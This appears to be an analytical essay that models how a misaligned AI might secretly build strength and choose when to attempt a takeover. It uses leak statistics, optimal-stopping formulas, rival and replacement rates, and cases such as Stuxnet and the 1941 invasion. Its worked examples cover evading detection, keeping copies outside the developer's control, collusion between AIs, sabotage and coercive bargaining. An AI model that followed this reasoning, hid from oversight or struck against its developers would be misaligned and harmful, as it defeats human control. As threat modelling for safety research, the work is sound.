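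The real odds may be better than this for the intruder, because Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody discovered, and none of those intruders was as capable as a superintelligent AI. They may also be worse, because an AI would probably need access to many systems. If it had ten separate footholds, each with an average life of 393 days and a constant chance of discovery, the first discovery would come after about 39 days on average. That would matter more if finding one foothold helped defenders find the others. In 34 per cent of Mandiant's cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outside body other than the attacker, but such warnings would help much less if every intrusion looked different.

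### Human helpers and the chance of a leak

An AI without robots would need people for physical work, and perhaps also to sign contracts, open accounts or persuade others. Each helper who knows the secret can reveal it.

The best-known attempt to put a number on this is by the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that the vast conspiracies behind supposedly faked moon landings or hidden cancer cures could not have stayed secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that every conspirator has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as the rate of exposure per year. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret has come out by year t is then:

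L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

If the group grows or shrinks, the rate changes from moment to moment, and the formula has to add up the rates along the way:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

The original paper multiplied the length of the whole period by the rate at its end, instead of integrating the rate over the period. As a result, for a group whose members were dying off, the chance of having already been exposed appeared to fall with time, which is impossible. Somebody pointed this out in the journal's *Reader Comments*, and Grimes (2016) supplied the second formula in *Correction*. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

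To estimate p, he took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The American National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which he counted as involving 30,000 people over six years, gave an estimate of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure, 4.20 in a million. A scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI, involving 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million.

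If an AI has 1,000 human helpers who all know the secret throughout a thirty-month build-up, the lowest value of p gives a yearly exposure rate of 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1000, or about 0.0041. This adds up to 0.0102 over the whole period, which corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of a leak. With the highest value of p, the yearly rate is about 0.217 and the total is 0.543, which corresponds to a 42 per cent chance.

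| Helpers who know | Chance of a leak in 30 months, lowest p | Chance of a leak in 30 months, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 90% |

If the AI instead recruited its 1,000 helpers at a steady pace, the higher chance under the corrected formula would be 25 per cent, because most of them would know the secret for only part of the time.

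These numbers are a rough guide at best, because the two values of p differ by a factor of sixty. At the lower value, a few hundred human helpers add little to an AI's risk of discovery. At the higher value, about 1,100 people are enough to produce the 2 per cent monthly chance of discovery in the opening example.

The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many conspiracies have never come to light, so a sample of exposed ones may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. He also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as conspirators, which makes people look better at keeping secrets. If only 300 of the 30,000 agency staff had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a p a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged both points and deliberately used the large numbers to be generous to the conspirators.

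Hagen's other objections help an AI more. Leaks often fail to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, and Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked at the National Security Agency, revealed some of the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Many conspiracies also need only temporary secrecy. An AI would need to hide only until it was strong enough to stop hiding, unlike a moon-landing hoax, which would have to stay secret forever.

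### The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency

The formula assumes that every member knows everything, but covert groups can limit what each member knows, which makes them less efficient. Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit gave this problem its usual name, the efficiency/security trade-off, in a 2007 paper on criminal networks. Duxbury and Haynie (2019), in *Criminal network security*, describe it as a constant balance between evading the police and communicating and coordinating well enough to do business.

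Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers produced a formal version in 2009, using game theory to find the pattern of contacts that best balances secrecy against the flow of information. A toy example shows why no pattern is best at both. Suppose a group has ten members, and when the police catch one, they also find everyone that member talks to. If all ten talk to one another, a message reaches anybody in one step, but a single arrest exposes the whole group. If they form a chain, each talking only to their neighbours, an arrest exposes fewer than three people on average, but a message from one end to the other takes nine steps and fails if any link breaks.

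The right balance between strength and secrecy depends on the opponent. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models a terrorist organisation in which sharing information widely makes the group more effective but also more vulnerable. How much more vulnerable depends on the authorities' resources, their strategy and how much they can learn from detainees.

The balance also shifts over time. DAIS's *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, a summary from a defence research programme, reports that the networks behind eleven attacks became more connected as the year of the attack approached. This would be expected if members can prepare separately but have to coordinate to act. An AI with scattered helpers and plans might likewise be most visible just before its attempt. But all eleven networks went on to attack, so they cannot show how often others stayed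 loosely connected and gave up.

The problem is especially severe for people planning a coup. They need enough officers to take control, but any officer they approach may report them, and one who refuses still knows about the plot. If each approach had a 5 per cent chance of ending in a report, plotters who approached five officers would escape exposure 77 per cent of the time, and those who approached twenty only 36 per cent of the time. Plotters therefore have reason to keep the inner circle small and hope that others will join once the coup seems to be winning. Grimes's formula leaves out this risk because it is based on the years people spend keeping a secret and doesn't include the moment they are first told. Machiavelli noticed the danger of that early stage, remarking in 1517 that many conspiracies "have been revealed and crushed in their very beginning" (quoted in Grimes, 2021, *Medical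 disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*).

People can work for an AI without knowing that it is an AI or what it wants, as the helper in Yudkowsky's story does. Coup plotters mostly lack this option. Such helpers cannot betray a secret they have never heard, but they can still notice that their instructions are strange, so the option becomes less useful as the work gets more unusual.

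An operation can also continue after it is discovered. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, studied a Montreal drug network that police investigated for two years. The police seized eleven shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. A covert group can therefore be watched closely for a long time without any arrests to warn it, so an AI could not safely assume that people had noticed nothing just because they had not acted.

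### Whether copies of one AI would leak

An AI might avoid human helpers by using copies of itself. Bostrom thinks an AI would keep secrets better than a human organisation because its copies would share its goals. Copies have no families to protect, no careers to save and no need of money for themselves. If they all want the same result, an investigator has little to offer one of them to make it betray the others.

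This advantage depends on the copies wanting the same outcome. Two copies that each want power for themselves are rivals, however similar they are. Even when copies share a goal, investigators could offer one of them a deal that serves that goal better than a risky takeover. That copy might accept, and the others would have the same reason to accept.

Copies of an AI also leave traces that human conspirators do not, because each copy runs on a computer whose owner may log everything it does. Copies have to send messages to coordinate, and anyone with access to the logs can read messages written in ordinary language. However, a large system may produce more records than its staff could ever check. Very similar copies might also need fewer messages than people do, because each can guess what the others will decide.

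Copies of a model do not always behave alike. Today's language models choose their words partly at random, and each copy has a different task and a different conversation behind it. One in a great many might confess, make a careless mistake or refuse to go along. The risk grows with the number of copies, and an AI could run far more copies than any conspiracy has members. If a million copies were each as discreet as the staff in Grimes's PRISM estimate, with 4.09 chances in a million of leaking per year, and leaked independently, they would produce about four leaks a year. Keeping the yearly chance of any leak below 5 per cent would require each copy to be about eighty times less likely to leak.

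Grimes's own formula underestimates the risk of exposure for groups this large. Its yearly rate can never exceed one, so even a billion conspirators would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping their secret for a year. Multiplying the number of copies by p, as in the last calculation, avoids the problem.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If all copies behaved identically in the same situation, a million copies facing that situation would be no more likely to leak than one. That would help the AI until some circumstance made one copy confess, because anyone who could recreate that circumstance could then get the rest to confess too. Real copies would fall somewhere between independent and identical, because they would share general tendencies but face very different situations.

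Baccara and Bar-Isaac's point about detainees applies especially to copies. A captured human conspirator may stay silent under questioning, but investigators who obtain a copy of an AI can run it repeatedly from the same starting point, ask it the same question thousands of times in different settings and examine the computations behind its answers. They might not learn where the other copies were, but they would learn a good deal about how those copies behave. There is no known hidden build-up by AI copies from which to estimate p as Grimes did, so how well copies would keep a secret remains a matter of argument.

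### Bulky reserves and reserves of information

Tripling a margin made of chips, factories or armed machines takes roughly three times the space, electricity and money, and more people could notice it. Premise 2 is most convincing for this kind of margin.

Other reserves consist only of information: designs, plans, passwords, knowledge of an opponent's weaknesses, or inactive copies of the AI itself. The weights of a large model, the numbers that store what it has learned, fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Extra copies need no new building and hardly any electricity while they aren't running. Premise 2 is weak for reserves of this kind because their footprint barely grows with their size.

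Information leaves traces mostly when the AI acquires it. A company can watch for model weights being copied out of its systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat protecting model weights as a matter of national security. After that, a stored copy is much harder to notice than a running one.

A margin made only of information has limited uses. An inactive copy lets the AI start again after being shut down, but it adds no force until it has chips to run on. A weapon design needs a laboratory or a factory before it can hurt anyone. An AI with only this kind of margin could recover from some kinds of bad luck, but it would be no stronger against opponents more powerful than it had expected. To correct that, it would have to gather bulky resources.

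Stored information also loses value. Companies change passwords and fix flaws in their software. Rivals build better models, so a copy of a model that was among the most capable in the world when the AI stored it might be mediocre two years later. The AI would have to keep renewing its reserve by entering somebody's systems or training a new model, and people might notice either one.

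## How long to build before acting

An AI whose reserves lose value, and which people may discover in any month, has to decide when to stop preparing. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a situation change and chooses when to act, and waiting brings both gains and risks. The best time to act also determines the AI's margin, which is whatever it has gathered by then.

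### The best moment to act

A simple answer needs only two rates. The first is the growth rate, g, which is how fast preparation reduces the remaining chance of failure. If the AI prepares for t years and strikes while still hidden, let its chance of success be 1 − e^(−gt), where e is about 2.718. When g is 1 a year, the chance of failure falls to 37 per cent after one year, 14 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. Each year removes the same share of the remaining chance of failure, so each adds less to the chance of success than the year before.

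The detection rate, h, is the chance per year that people discover a build-up that is still hidden. The AI's chance of staying hidden for t years is e^(−ht). An h of 0.25 a year is about 2 per cent a month, as in the opening example, and gives the AI a 78 per cent chance of getting through the first year. Suppose for now that discovery means total failure. The overall chance of taking control is then:

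e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−gt))

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at a rate of g e^(−gt). It also puts the chance the AI already has, 1 − e^(−gt), at risk at a rate of h. The AI should wait while the gain is larger than the expected loss and act when they are equal:

g e^(−gt) = h(1 − e^(−gt))

Solving for t gives the best time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

t* = ln(1 + g/h)/g

An attempt at that time succeeds with a chance of g/(g + h).

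With g at 1 and h at 0.25, an AI that has prepared for one year has a 63 per cent chance of success. Another month would raise this to 66 per cent, a relative gain of nearly 5 per cent, with a 2 per cent risk of discovery, so it should wait. After two years, another month brings a relative gain of about 1 per cent, less than the risk of discovery, so it has waited too long. The best time to act is after 1.6 years.

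| Detection rate h (g = 1 a year) | Best time to act | Chance of success if still hidden | Chance of still being hidden | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 years | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 years | 95% | 86% | 82% |

These figures are an illustration. Nobody has measured g or h for any AI, and real preparation would not follow such a smooth curve. In this model, the margin worth building depends only on the ratio of g to h. If both doubled, the AI would act in half the time with the same chance of success. To have a 99 per cent chance when it strikes, its growth rate would have to be 99 times the detection rate.

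Mandiant's median of 122 days to detect spies corresponds to a detection rate, h, of about 2.1 a year. An AI with that h and a g of 1 should act after less than five months. Its chance of success would then be 33 per cent if it were still hidden, and 14 per cent overall.

A cautious AI can lower its overall chance of success by waiting too long. In the middle row of the table, waiting until an attempt had a 95 per cent chance of success would take three years, and people would more likely than not discover the AI first. Its overall chance of success would fall from 53 to 45 per cent. Small mistakes in timing matter much less. Acting five months too early or seven months too late would lower that chance by only about two percentage points, so even people who knew both rates could not closely predict the date of an attempt.

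The value of winning does not change the best time to act either, because the chance of winning peaks at the same moment whatever that value is. The value does affect whether the AI begins at all. If the overall chance of winning is 53 per cent, an AI that needs 55 per cent to break even would never start, while one that needs 10 per cent would.

### Detection that rises with size

A constant detection rate h understates the risk to an AI that gathers bulky resources, since larger data centres and more helpers are easier to notice. If the rate rises over time, the AI should still act when its chance of success equals g/(g + h), where h is the rate at that moment.

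Suppose h starts at 0.25 and doubles every year. The best time to act then comes earlier, at 1.1 years instead of 1.6. The chance that an attempt at that point succeeds falls from 80 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance of success falls from 53 to 44 per cent. A build-up that grows more visible therefore leads to an earlier and weaker attempt.

The AI might lower its risk of discovery by doing less. *Spies in a barrel* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar choice in counterintelligence, in which a state learns about foreign agents from their past activity and the agents can do less to reveal less. Whether this would help an AI depends on how quickly the risk of discovery falls as it slows down. If half the pace meant half the risk, the ratio of its growth rate g to its discovery risk h would stay the same, and the AI would reach the same strength in twice the time.

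Slowing down helps if the risk falls faster than the pace. Suppose that at full pace g is 1 and h is 0.25. Of that h, 0.05 is a background risk that the AI runs even when idle, and the other 0.2 is proportional to the square of its pace. At half pace, g would be 0.5 and h would be 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.1, so g/h would rise from 4 to 5. The AI's overall chance of success would rise from 53 to 58 per cent, but the build-up would take 3.6 years instead of 1.6. Going even slower would make things worse, because the background risk would keep accumulating while the AI gained very little.

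### An AI that can still strike when people discover it

Discovery may come too late to stop the AI entirely. Let c be the share of its chance of success that the AI keeps if it strikes as soon as people discover it. Discovery then costs it only 1 − c of that chance, so the derivation goes through as before with (1 − c)h in place of h. The strength it can afford becomes:

g/(g + (1 − c)h)

With g at 1, h at 0.25 and c at one half, the AI would wait 2.2 years. It would then have an 89 per cent chance of success if still hidden, and its overall chance, allowing for earlier discovery, would be 63 per cent. If c were 1, discovery would not reduce its chance of success, and it could go on preparing until people noticed. If people could quickly disable a discovered AI, c would be lower, which would push the AI towards an earlier and weaker attempt even before anyone discovered it.

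An AI could try to raise c by preparing for discovery. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, describes a misaligned AI called Agent-4 that knows its developer may well find out what it wants. It makes contingency plans and arranges to have copies of itself outside the developer's control. When the American government later orders the developer to shut it down, only the copies the developer controls stop running.

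In the scenario, this deprives Agent-4 of most of its computing power for a time, so c is well below 1. Contingency plans also leave traces. An AI that sets up an escape route may raise h more than it raises c, and would then do better without one.

### Very fast growth

These examples used a growth rate of 1 a year. An AI that improved very quickly might have a g of 50, which would remove about 60 per cent of its remaining chance of failure every week. With h still at 0.25, its best time to act would be after 39 days. Its chance of success would then be above 99 per cent if it were still hidden, and about 97 per cent overall. To hold the overall chance to 80 per cent, people would have to discover the AI within about four months on average.

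Very fast growth might also make detection harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that assurances from human oversight will break down as AI systems surpass people's ability to notice or understand bad behaviour. The ratio of g to h would then rise because g would be higher and h lower, and the conflict between strength and secrecy would almost disappear.

But this requires the AI's whole strength to grow that quickly, not just its intelligence. The largest data centres take close to two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and with present construction methods an AI could not secretly finish one in 39 days, however well it planned. If it needed such a building, or anything as slow to make, its g would be nearer to 1 than to 50. Bostrom and Davis disagree about this same question of how easily intelligence turns into power.

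### When waiting gains nothing

Saklakov (2026) reaches a very different answer about timing in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) must choose between seizing control and cooperating with people who might shut it down, and the best time for it to seize control is either immediately or never.

In his model, the AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it keeps running. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so that a reward one period away is worth γ times as much as a reward now. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each period, after which it earns nothing. Seizing control has a one-time cost of C but always succeeds, and the AI then runs forever without any risk. The values of the two choices are:

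Cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Seizing control: γ/(1 − γ) − C

In Saklakov's main example, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown p is 1 per cent per period. Cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of seizing control, so the AI should seize control if C is below 48.75. The small risk of shutdown matters so much because it recurs in every period and roughly halves the value of a very long future. A less patient AI with a higher risk of shutdown, with γ at 0.9 and p at 10 per cent, would seize control only if C were below about 3.7.

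In Saklakov's model, the AI never benefits from delay because nothing improves while it waits. If a certain victory isn't worth its cost today, it won't be tomorrow, and if it is, waiting only adds more chances of shutdown. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or less costly. An AI would want to build a margin of strength in exactly that case, so his model cannot show how large the margin should be. He also concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will turn to confrontation by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. His example supports this only when the cost of fighting is fairly low, because the far-sighted AI in it keeps cooperating if the cost is 50.

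His example gives an intermediate answer if the AI can fail. Suppose that an attempt does not itself reduce the AI's payoff, but failure leaves it with nothing. An immediate attempt is then better than permanent cooperation only if its chance of success is above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent. If the AI starts with no chance of success, and that chance rises along the curve from the stopping problem with a g of 0.05 per period, its best plan is to cooperate for 39 periods and then strike with an 86 per cent chance of success. If it earned nothing by cooperating, it would strike after 25 periods with a 71 per cent chance.

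The reward for cooperating therefore makes the AI more patient and gives it a larger margin. In the stopping problem, where the AI earned nothing while it prepared, the value of the prize had no effect on timing. An AI that is well rewarded for cooperating is less likely to attempt a takeover, but if it does plan one, it has reason to prepare longer, which gives people more time to discover it.

### Waiting for the right occasion

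The chance of success may also rise and fall with events. For example, a government in a crisis might respond slowly for a few weeks and then recover. Political scientists have studied this kind of timing for secrets that lose their value once used.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a country should risk revealing a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon, and when it should save it for a more important event. He illustrated the choice with a die. His payoffs match a game in which a player pays the number rolled each time he passes and wins double the number when he acts. On average, acting on the first roll earns $7, waiting for a three or higher earns the most, $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3 because the player pays for too many passes.

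Thirty-five years later, Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to secret ways of entering an opponent's computers. The stealth, S, of such a resource is the chance that it will still work next year if used now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if left unused. The stakes, s, are how much the current situation matters. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones, and chooses a threshold, T, for the stakes below which it will not act.

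If G(T) is the average gain when the owner acts and w is a discount factor for next year's gains, the value V of the resource is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers years when the stakes are high enough. The owner then takes the gain and keeps the resource with probability S. The second part covers years when they are too low, and the owner gains nothing but keeps the resource with probability P. V appears on both sides because a surviving resource is worth as much next year as it is now. Solving for V gives:

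V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev again set the stakes by rolling a die, with w at 0.9. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the best threshold is three, which gives the resource a value of 5.77. If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth 0.05, the owner should act whatever the stakes, because the resource will probably be gone next year. Greater stealth also lowers the threshold, since an owner who is more likely to keep the resource after using it has less to lose by acting now.

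Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge that it had low persistence, because it relied on four unknown software flaws, and fixing any of them could have weakened it. Its stealth was good, and it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a nuclear weapon. All three considerations favoured using the worm immediately, and they think this is what happened. The gain was modest, probably a delay of about six months.

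This supports the model less than it seems to, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence, stealth and stakes after they knew what the attackers had done. In *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, Axelrod points out that flaws even in common browsers often survive for months and sometimes for years, so an outsider could easily have guessed a higher persistence for one of Stuxnet's components. One of their cases goes against the model. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then began investing in supplies elsewhere. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports and could probably have kept that power in reserve for years, so Axelrod and Iliev think it should have waited for much higher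 stakes. An AI could also misjudge its timing.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes in this model are too vague to measure, and that politicians in tense situations consider everything high-stakes. They add the losses that follow discovery, such as damaged relations between states, which Axelrod and Iliev's equation does not list separately. If gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, Paulson and Griffin find that the owner should use the weapon at once or never. This matches Saklakov's result, because in both models nothing gets better with time.

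When they let gains wander randomly, the best time to act became much less clear. In their version of Stuxnet, immediate use was best in every simulation if the gains changed little from one step to the next, but in only about 35 per cent if the gains changed a lot. But they picked the best time in each simulation after seeing the whole course of events, which no attacker can do. An attacker who could not see ahead might still have been right to choose immediate use every time.

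Axelrod and Iliev's equation can be applied to a takeover by setting stealth to zero, because the AI cannot make the same open attempt twice. Persistence becomes the chance of staying hidden for another year, e^(−h), where h is the yearly hazard of detection. Suppose a die roll represents how favourable the circumstances are each year, and there is no discounting. With h at 1, the AI should act on a roll of two or more. With h at 0.25 it should wait for a four or more, and with h at 0.05 for a five or more. Better hiding therefore lets the AI wait for more favourable circumstances as well as grow stronger. By the same logic, Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders that seeing few attacks while the stakes are low or moderate does not mean they are safe, because a capable attacker may be waiting.

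### Replacement by newer versions

An AI can lose its chance to act even if no one discovers it. Its developer may replace it with a newer model because the newer one is better, and the new model may have different goals. Suppose this happens at a rate m and ends the AI's chances as completely as discovery would. Then m adds to the discovery rate h, and the strength worth building before acting is g/(g + h + m).

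If replacement comes after one year on average, m is 1. With g at 1 and h at 0.25, the AI should act after about seven months, when it has a 44 per cent chance of success, compared with 1.6 years and 80 per cent when nothing threatens to replace it. Its overall chance drops from 53 to 21 per cent. Hiding better hardly helps, because even if people could never discover the AI, it would have only a 50 per cent chance of success when it acted and 25 per cent overall, the same as in the top row of the table. It also lacks the time to work slowly and quietly.

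A known retirement date harms the AI less than a random one. If it knew it had exactly one year, it could prepare until the last day and strike with a 63 per cent chance of success, or 49 per cent overall. Developers often decide when to retire a model based on how the next one turns out, so the AI might know the date only roughly.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* defines an early schemer as an AI that secretly works against its developers in pursuit of its own goals and has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future, either itself or through a successor. Such an AI should expect more capable models to make it obsolete. The AI in the paper's story never attempts a takeover, although the stopping rule might suggest that it would attack immediately. It sometimes does subtle sabotage and looks out for opportunities, but it finds none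 worth the risk of getting caught, and its successor later takes over.

The early AI could try to get the successor to carry on its goals. Redwood Research considers three ways this might happen and doubts all of them. The two models might want the same things, but that is impossible if each wants something for itself, and unlikely if training produces one of many possible sets of goals. The successor might reward the earlier model for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms before the successor exists. Or the early model might secretly shape the successor's goals during training, but it would have to succeed where its own developers had failed.

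If all three are as unlikely as Redwood Research thinks, the early AI has a good reason to make a deal with people. It could reveal what it knows about its own misalignment in exchange for resources to spend later on its goals. Without a deal, it can expect almost nothing from behaving well, so a deal would remove most of its reason for a desperate attempt. The main obstacle is that the AI has to believe people will keep their side of the deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* applies the idea even to a model already withdrawn from use, which could point out past sabotage because it has no other good way to pursue its goals.

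### Rival AIs

Other developers' AIs impose a similar deadline. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat it as a race. The first AI to become capable of an attack needs a certain time to plan and carry one out. A second AI follows after a lag and then needs time to set up its defence. The first one ends up alone in power if:

attack time < lag + defence time

They calculate that a single winner is almost certain with a lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, each with a little uncertainty. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. They tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, because work on computer security suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though defenders may gain it as investment grows.

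The right-hand side of the inequality also limits how long the first AI can build. If the nearest rival is four months behind and needs two months to defend itself, the first AI has six months. With g at 1 and h at 0.25, it would have a 39 per cent chance of success if undetected, or 35 per cent overall, far below what it could reach in 1.6 years. The calculation assumes that the rival wants to stop the first AI and knows that it must. A rival loyal to its developers might stop it more effectively by telling them, in which case the rival's effect belongs in h.

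A simple model from online debate about AI risk combines both kinds of growth. It assumes that an AI has to defeat people first and then every competing AI, and that each competitor is equally likely to win the final struggle. The AI's overall chance of success is therefore its chance of defeating people, P(t), divided by the effective number of competing AIs, N(t), which counts stronger rivals as more than one and weaker rivals as less than one.

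If P starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by half every year, P reaches 100 per cent after a little under seven years. By then there are about 15 competitors, so the AI's overall chance, P/N, has risen to about 7 per cent. P can rise no further and each new rival lowers the overall chance, so the AI does best to strike then. If the two growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, and the AI does best to strike on the first day, whether its starting chance is 1 per cent, 10 per cent or a thousandth of a per cent.

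In this model, the AI either acts immediately or waits until P reaches its ceiling. P grows by a constant proportion until then, so if waiting is worthwhile at the start, it remains worthwhile until the ceiling. In the stopping problem, the relative gain from waiting shrinks steadily, so the AI acts at some point in between.

Quick plans also do better in the model. A plan whose chance of defeating people levelled off at 50 per cent after three years would face only 3.4 competitors and have an overall chance of about 15 per cent, twice that of the slower plan that was certain to beat people. Rivals are another reason for an AI to accept a thin margin.

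Its most surprising prediction is that weak AIs attack first. A slowly improving AI knows that stronger ones will overtake it, so it has nothing to gain by waiting, and people would see many failed early attempts. If people responded by tightening security generally, P would fall for every later AI. But the prediction requires an AI to care so much about long-term control that a 1 per cent chance of it is worth the likely consequences of failure. The AI in Redwood Research's story has similar odds and holds back.

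### Cooperation among AIs

Dividing by N also assumes that AIs with different goals must eventually fight. They might instead cooperate, sharing knowledge so that P grows faster than N, and then fight or divide the results. The same debate includes an argument that such alliances would break down. Suppose two AIs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both wait. If only one attacks, its chance rises to 51 per cent and the other's falls to 10. If both attack at once, each has a 20 per cent chance. Attacking is better whatever the other does, so both attack, and each has a 20 per cent chance instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides acting sensibly for themselves both do worse than if they had cooperated.

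A security dilemma like the one between people and an AI could also break up an alliance between two AIs, even if neither wanted a fight. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational opponents could become more likely to attack because each fears that the other will attack out of fear.

But the breakdown depends on the aggressor's chance of winning. If attacking first gave it a 45 per cent chance instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other to wait would have no reason to attack. Critics of the argument answer that AIs could agree on a compromise, such as pursuing a mixture of their two goals in proportion to their strength, because rational opponents usually gain from avoiding a damaging fight. The agreement would be hard to keep once one side became strong enough to break it. Some expect AIs to manage this better than people do, because they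 might be able to show one another their actual goals and reasoning, though nobody has demonstrated this for advanced AI systems.

In the AI Futures scenario, cooperation works for a while. Agent-4 joins forces with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese AI, because each would otherwise probably end up powerless beside the United States. They merge their operations so thoroughly that neither can seize power alone. According to the author's commentary, each would ideally cooperate while this was useful and betray the other as soon as it could win without it. Their mutual dependence prevents such a betrayal.

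Later, the two AIs estimate their joint chance of taking over at 10 per cent. They could gather more resources, but a better-aligned American AI called Elara-3 is improving faster because it has far more computing power, so waiting would weaken their position. In the model with N competitors, they should attack immediately. They do try to turn people against one another, and when this fails to start a world war, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-1, by now called Deep-2, gets half of outer space, while Agent-4 and Elara-3 each get a quarter. Elara-3 accepts because a war would be terrible even if it won, and the three AIs design a new AI to enforce the agreement.

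This is fiction, and its author says that the deal could as plausibly have collapsed into war. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although he adds that similar things often happen in the war games they run. The scenario is useful because it includes the option of making a deal, which the stopping problem leaves out. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of winning could still do great damage while losing, and people might give up a lot to avoid that.

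Bargaining can make strength valuable even if the AI never uses it. A takeover attempt that would probably fail may be worth little, but threatening one may still get the AI more than it could expect from cooperating without a threat. This gives the AI a reason to build up even when no feasible amount of preparation would make victory likely. But a threat works only if the other side believes it. Agent-4 and Deep-2, for example, have to tell Elara-3 about their weapons, and Elara-3 tells the White House. Before making its first offer, an AI that intends to bargain must therefore be strong enough to survive being noticed.

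## Whether people recognise a build-up for what it is

People may notice an AI's build-up without understanding it, so being noticed does not necessarily put the AI in trouble. The stopping problem left out this possibility by representing discovery with a single rate, h, as if people learned everything at once. Premise 3 requires people to see that something unusual is going on, trace it to whoever is behind it and infer its purpose.

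A supplier that rents computing power to a company secretly run by an AI sees the build-up but does not trace it to the AI. If people had a 90 per cent chance of seeing a build-up in time, a 70 per cent chance of then tracing it and a 50 per cent chance of then understanding it, they would recognise it less than a third of the time.

Slow interpretation also gives the AI time. In the stopping problem, an AI that faced Mandiant's discovery rate for spies, about 2.1 a year, had a 14 per cent chance of success overall. Suppose instead that 2.1 is the rate at which people first see something, and that they then need another year on average to trace and understand it. If the AI can keep building in the meantime, its best moment to act comes after about ten months instead of less than five, and its overall chance rises to 38 per cent. Cutting the discovery rate to about a quarter would raise its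 chance by the same amount.

### Four military build-ups

Armies can seldom hide who they belong to, so military history mainly shows whether observers can infer the purpose of a build-up. Before most large attacks, the defenders saw forces gathering and knew whose they were, but still had to judge whether, where and when those forces would strike.

Before invading the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Germany moved about three million soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks towards the border. The force was too large to hide, and the Soviet leadership received many warnings. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, reported that an attack was coming, and Winston Churchill sent Stalin a warning in April. German reconnaissance aircraft flew over Soviet territory for weeks, and on the evening before the invasion a German deserter crossed the border and said that the attack would begin before dawn.

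Germany had spread the story that the troops were in the east to rest and train for an invasion of Britain, out of reach of British bombers. Stalin had his own reasons to believe something similar, because he doubted that Hitler would start a war in the east before finishing the one in the west, expected demands before any attack, and suspected Britain of trying to drag him into the fighting. He allowed an alert only in the final hours, and many units received it after the bombing had started. By their own count, the Soviets lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground. Germany later took millions of prisoners and reached the outskirts of Moscow, although it lost the war.

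Nearly every sign Stalin saw of the German build-up in 1941 fitted both preparation for an attack on the Soviet Union and training for an invasion of Britain, because troops look much the same in either case. Similarly, a company that buys chips to sell computing power looks much like one that buys them for any other reason.

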